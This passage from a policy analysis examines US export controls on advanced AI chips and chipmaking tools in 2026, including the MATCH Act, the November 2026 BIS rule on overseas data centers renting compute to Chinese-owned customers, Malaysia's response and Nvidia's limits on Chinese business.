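The study also proposes replacing rules based on a tool's declared use with limits on what it can do, such as how accurately it lines up successive layers. This would address buyers who say they want a machine for older chips. One of its examples, SMIC's testing of a 28-nanometer tool on 7-nanometer chips, is less convincing because the study links to a news story about China's first domestic immersion machine. If that is the tool in question, no export control on finished machines could have kept it from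 SMIC, and its existence suggests that ASML's dominance may weaken.

### The MATCH Act and the cost to toolmakers

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would turn some of these ideas into law. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026. It would ban selling or servicing key chipmaking tools, including immersion machines, in China. Allies would have a set period to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would impose stricter ones on its own.

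On December 8 IO+, a Dutch news site, reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait until the following year (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)). But the defense bill text released later that day included the Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The final wording may be milder than the April version.

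The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on December 9 to argue against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The Netherlands already restricts ASML, and its government objects partly because it thinks it should be the one to decide on a Dutch company's exports. The bill could also affect the Japanese toolmakers Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

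IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated €5 billion to €7 billion, or 15 to 21 percent of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. Morningstar added that ASML could redirect most of those sales to other customers because its machines are so sought after. If so, the lasting loss would be much smaller than either estimate, though ASML couldn't redirect the servicing of machines already in China.

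ASML's dependence on China was already falling. Chinese customers brought in nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, but their share is now about a fifth, according to IO+. Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2024, so that year's sales are a poor baseline for measuring the bill's cost.

### When a company turns away business

In 2024, ASML was still selling immersion lithography machines to China, although SMIC had been using such machines to make 7-nanometer chips for two years. The sales helped a rival's AI industry. They were also legal and worth billions, so it would be odd to blame ASML for them, but a policy that relied on toolmakers to hold back voluntarily would have failed.

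TSMC's decision to drop other suspicious customers is the closest example of a company refusing business on its own judgment. But it did so after the Sophgo scandal, when it faced a possible large penalty, so the threat of punishment probably mattered a great deal. TSMC's conduct after May 2025 suggests that such a threat can influence a company even when punishment is uncertain. The company reportedly kept following a rule that BIS might not have been able to enforce, at a time when another mistake would have been very damaging.

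The foundry reports are the clearest case of private checks giving BIS new information. If a designer says its chip is too weak to need a license, nobody applies for one, so before 2025 BIS might never have heard of the chip. Now the foundry either counts the transistors itself or, if the designer is authorized, tells BIS the designer's name and how many presumed-controlled chips it bought. How much diversion these reports have uncovered isn't public. Foundries collect the information because they would otherwise have to apply for a license for every advanced chip they make, and BIS could refuse.

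## Checks by data centers and cloud providers

A foundry knows who ordered a chip, but only a data center operator deals regularly with whoever is using it. The operator sets up the customer's account, sends the bills and can cut off the service. Until November 2026, US export rules made little use of this relationship, because a lawful owner outside China could generally rent chips to anyone.

### Renting instead of buying

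Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully imported 2,000 H200s in 2025, installed them in the state of Johor and rented them all to a developer in Hangzhou. The developer sends its data and software over the internet and gets back a trained model. The chips never leave Johor, and under BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 the service was not subject to the regulations. The developer gets most of what the license requirement was meant to deny it, although the operator can end the service at any time.

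Real arrangements can involve more companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian group. YTL, as the landlord, may have had a contract with only one of the other two companies.

Nobody has an exact count of the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that renting could add at least 60 percent to China's own supply in 2026, which would make rented chips about three-eighths of the total. ChinaTalk put that total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. Together, the estimates imply that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of roughly a million H100s, but this is only a rough guide because the methods differ.

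Contracts for future capacity also suggest heavy dependence on Chinese customers. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project, now in Shanghai, told the Straits Times that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new American rules (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). This is the guess of one anonymous person, who also said that operators reserve far more electricity than they may ever use, to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might not have been built even without the rules.

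### Approval in advance

BIS first tried a more cooperative approach, opening its "validated end-user" program to data centers in September 2024. BIS vets a company once, and the company can then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the company accepts security requirements, inspections and regular reporting.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have made approval much more valuable. BIS explained that chips a company received under an ordinary license would count against its host country's allowance, whereas an approved company would get its own allowance. The company that owned the chips was supposed to apply. In a case like the one in Johor, that company might have been neither the building's owner nor the final user.

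There is little public sign that companies took up the program. It offered faster licensing, which attracts applicants only where ordinary licensing is slow. The country allowances never took effect, and until November 2026 a data center in a Southeast Asian country such as Malaysia or Singapore could usually buy chips without a license if it wasn't Chinese-owned, so it had no reason to let American inspectors in. Companies in the Gulf did need licenses, but the best-known buyers there got individual ones, as Microsoft did for its data centers in the United Arab Emirates.

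### The rule of November 2026

The government had been considering limits on remote access since at least August. That month, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) predicted that the limits would mean more compliance work for Southeast Asian providers. BIS released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to submit comments.

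The main provision, § 744.24, is an end-use control. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A German subsidiary of Alibaba would count as Chinese. BIS will review applications case by case, which on paper is more lenient than the presumption of denial such a subsidiary has faced when trying to buy the chips itself.

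Morrison Foerster describe several features meant to prevent easy evasion:

- **Linked data centers.** An operator must add up the computing power at sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Splitting 2,000 H200s among four connected buildings would not help.
- **Later changes of use.** A data center that bought its chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer needs a license at that point, even if it bought them secondhand and never dealt with an American company.
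- **No minimum content.** US rules often ignore a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts. That allowance doesn't apply here, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't free them from the control.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

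Data centers that were already serving Chinese-owned customers above the threshold must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual, possibly because BIS doubted that it could forbid the service outright and relied instead on the operators' need for more chips. BIS treats a change of use as a transfer, which it can regulate, but the use of these data centers may not have changed since before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "significant but contestable".

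The deadline is also tight. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, which would be fast enough for an operator that applied promptly. But in the CSIS survey, companies with China as a main market reported a median of 210 days. At that speed, an operator that applied on the first day would get its answer four months late. The comment period ends only 29 days before the deadline, so BIS will have little time to fix any problems companies raise.

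A separate provision requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption covers only this provision, so an American cloud company in Johor can import chips without a license, but it needs one if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

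Chips inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule, since a domestic sale isn't an export. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without finalizing the proposal.

### What fits under 12 million TPP

A customer with 757 H200s has 11,984,824 TPP, which is under the limit. The 758th brings the total to 12,000,656. A customer with newer chips reaches the limit with fewer of them.

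| Chip | TPP | Chip that crosses the limit | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758th | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 574th | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about the 334th | 42 |

The limit is low enough to rule out the largest training runs. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 757 H200s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, the size that the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights covered. But a Chinese developer could use 757 H200s to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was near the frontier at the end of 2024, in about five months without its provider needing a license under § 744.24. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s.

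Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. Kimi K3 fits on three H200 servers, so a customer could stay under the limit while running 31 copies of it, which would be plenty for a hacking group.

It's unclear how to count several Chinese customers at the same site. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H200s, the data center is far below the limit if they are counted separately and well above it if they are counted together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up.

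A developer could also rent just under the limit from many unconnected operators. This would work reasonably well for running models, since each copy can run independently, but badly for training one large model, which needs fast connections among all the chips. There may not be enough operators, either. To rent the equivalent of a million H100s this way, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centers, and Malaysia has approved only 117. If operators comply, the rule should greatly reduce renting.

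### Who wrote it

Oddly, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diversion. President Trump acknowledged the tension within the administration and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

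BIS still has to process the applications and answer questions about wording that it says others wrote. If the statement is accurate, the small agency with the technical staff had less influence on the most important chip rule of the year than two bodies that don't issue export licenses. But BIS had known about renting for years and had left its 2009 opinion in place, so officials may have concluded that the rule would not get written if it were left to BIS.

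### Reactions from industry and abroad

Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to legal action (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), from CSIS, discusses the implications for industry and for competition with China. The two are connected because an operator that loses its Chinese customers needs others, and a Chinese developer that loses its rented Nvidia chips has a stronger reason to use Huawei's. According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace them.

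EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that on November 17 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing had less leverage on this issue than it might have had, because it was itself keeping licensed H200s off the mainland.

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five named countries, or at least has reacted most publicly. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment the country approved. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had halted, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). That was on November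 13, three days before BIS released the rule. Lenders were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls, so the figure doesn't measure the rule's effect.

The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. Before the rule came out, it was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that two days after the rule's release, the trade minister said Malaysia was seeking clarification from Washington and would notify all 117 approved projects once it had the official requirements. A Malaysian monitoring law could help BIS more than anything in BIS's own rule, because local officials can enter a building in Johor without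 asking a foreign government.

The main American step since publication was to add Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, to the US trade blacklist on November 24. Malaysia's trade ministry then had operators told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

That cooperation has limits. On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar described a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States. The November rule's data center provisions contain no such condition, so he may have been talking about a separate trade negotiation. His objection to limits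 on Chinese companies is still relevant, because § 744.24 depends on whether the customer is Chinese.

Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports, giving those countries a worse status under US export rules or blacklisting the companies involved. It has offered the five governments little in return. A country that passed a good monitoring law would have no assurance that BIS would drop its license requirement.

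### Knowing who the customer is

Data centers must carry out what BIS calls "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in the listed countries. O'Bagy objected that cloud companies can't identify the real user behind every account. The threshold largely resolves this problem. A customer who rents 758 H200s, which cost about $26.5 million at the price in the EarthMade case, negotiates a contract and talks to the operator's engineers, so the provider can look up who owns that customer. It doesn't have to investigate customers below the threshold, such as a student who rents one chip for an afternoon.

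Customers who hide behind someone else are hard to detect. A Chinese developer could divide its order among a hundred accounts, or have a Singapore startup with no Chinese owners rent the chips and pass on the access. BIS rules cover indirect access, but the license requirement depends on the operator's knowledge. An operator would have trouble claiming not to know if a startup with no products rented 2,000 H200s and all the traffic went to Hangzhou. But if the intermediary were patient and had a real business of its own, the operator might never find out who was using the chips.

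A Chinese developer might also stop meeting the definition if it moved its head office and parent company to Singapore, even if it kept the same owners and engineers. Ownership checks would reveal the move, but the rules still might not require a license.

Finding out what customers do with the chips is much harder than finding out who they are, and the recommender exception depends on knowing what they do. ByteDance, for example, runs TikTok's recommender system and also develops language models, and the same chips can do both. A company like that could truthfully describe a rented cluster as serving recommendations in March and use it to train a language model in April. The workload classifiers that Ansari describes might not catch a customer who tried to disguise its workload. Nvidia's recent chips can also keep a customer's data encrypted so that the operator can't read it.

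Checking who owns a customer intrudes on privacy much less than inspecting its work. Learning that a customer's parent company is in Beijing reveals little beyond what a bank would already ask. Inspecting the customer's work could expose trade secrets and personal data, and customers with no connection to China would have good reason to leave a provider that did it. A sensible compromise would be for operators to verify ownership, record how many chips each large customer uses, and rely on signed statements about the work. The recommender exception would then depend mostly on customers' own statements, a weakness BIS could reduce by capping how much computing power a customer may claim under it.

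The harm to trade depends more on who must apply for a license than on the checks themselves. In the five named countries, a Malaysian-owned cloud company must now wait for a license to buy chips that a nearby American competitor can import immediately, even though both may have only local customers. This rule is probably good for American cloud companies and simple for BIS to administer, but it penalizes honest providers for where they are based and gives them no way to earn an exemption by checking their customers well.

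### Voluntary checks and legal duties

The best-known cooperative arrangement involves G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates with former ties to China. Under pressure from Washington, G42 sold its Chinese investments and said it would phase out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

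G42 went further than the November rule requires, since a data center can comply with § 744.24 and still be full of Huawei equipment. But the arrangement was not entirely voluntary, because G42 needed a license for American chips and made its promises to a government that could refuse one. G42 was also a single large company with state backing and billions of dollars at stake. Negotiating such an agreement with each of Malaysia's 117 data centers would take years, and a company like Speedmatrix would have had little reason to ask for one.

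Nvidia's limit on its customers is closer to a purely private check. In early November, it reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the same limit as a 49 percent cap on Chinese business.

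For large providers, that cap is far looser than the rule. If revenue is proportional to chips, a provider with 20,000 H200s could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese customers, about 13 times as many as the rule allows without a license. Nvidia's cap would be stricter than the rule only for providers with fewer than about 1,500 H200s, which matter least. A percentage cap also lets a provider add Chinese customers as it grows. The cap might help Nvidia avoid supplying companies that exist mainly to serve China, but it would do little to limit China's computing power. Even this measure came more than two months after reports that Washington was considering controls.

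The legal duty covers even providers that would never volunteer. If BIS catches careless providers, the duty also keeps careful ones from losing customers to them. Nobody knows yet how often BIS will catch them. Data centers have until February to get their licenses, and until someone checks, an operator that ignores the rule will look much like one with no Chinese customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

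Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 because, as he told Congress, "physical export controls" don't apply to remote access. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself, so a license requirement would no longer have to depend on shipping a chip or changing its use. BIS could then require licenses for the older arrangements that it now only threatens to restrict in the future, and potentially for Chinese customers' use of data centers in the United States.

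A future administration could withdraw the November rule as easily as this one issued it, but a statute would leave the underlying power in place.

The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. Bloomberg reported that the text of the annual defense bill included three chip bills, but this one was not among them. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Lawler will have to reintroduce the bill.
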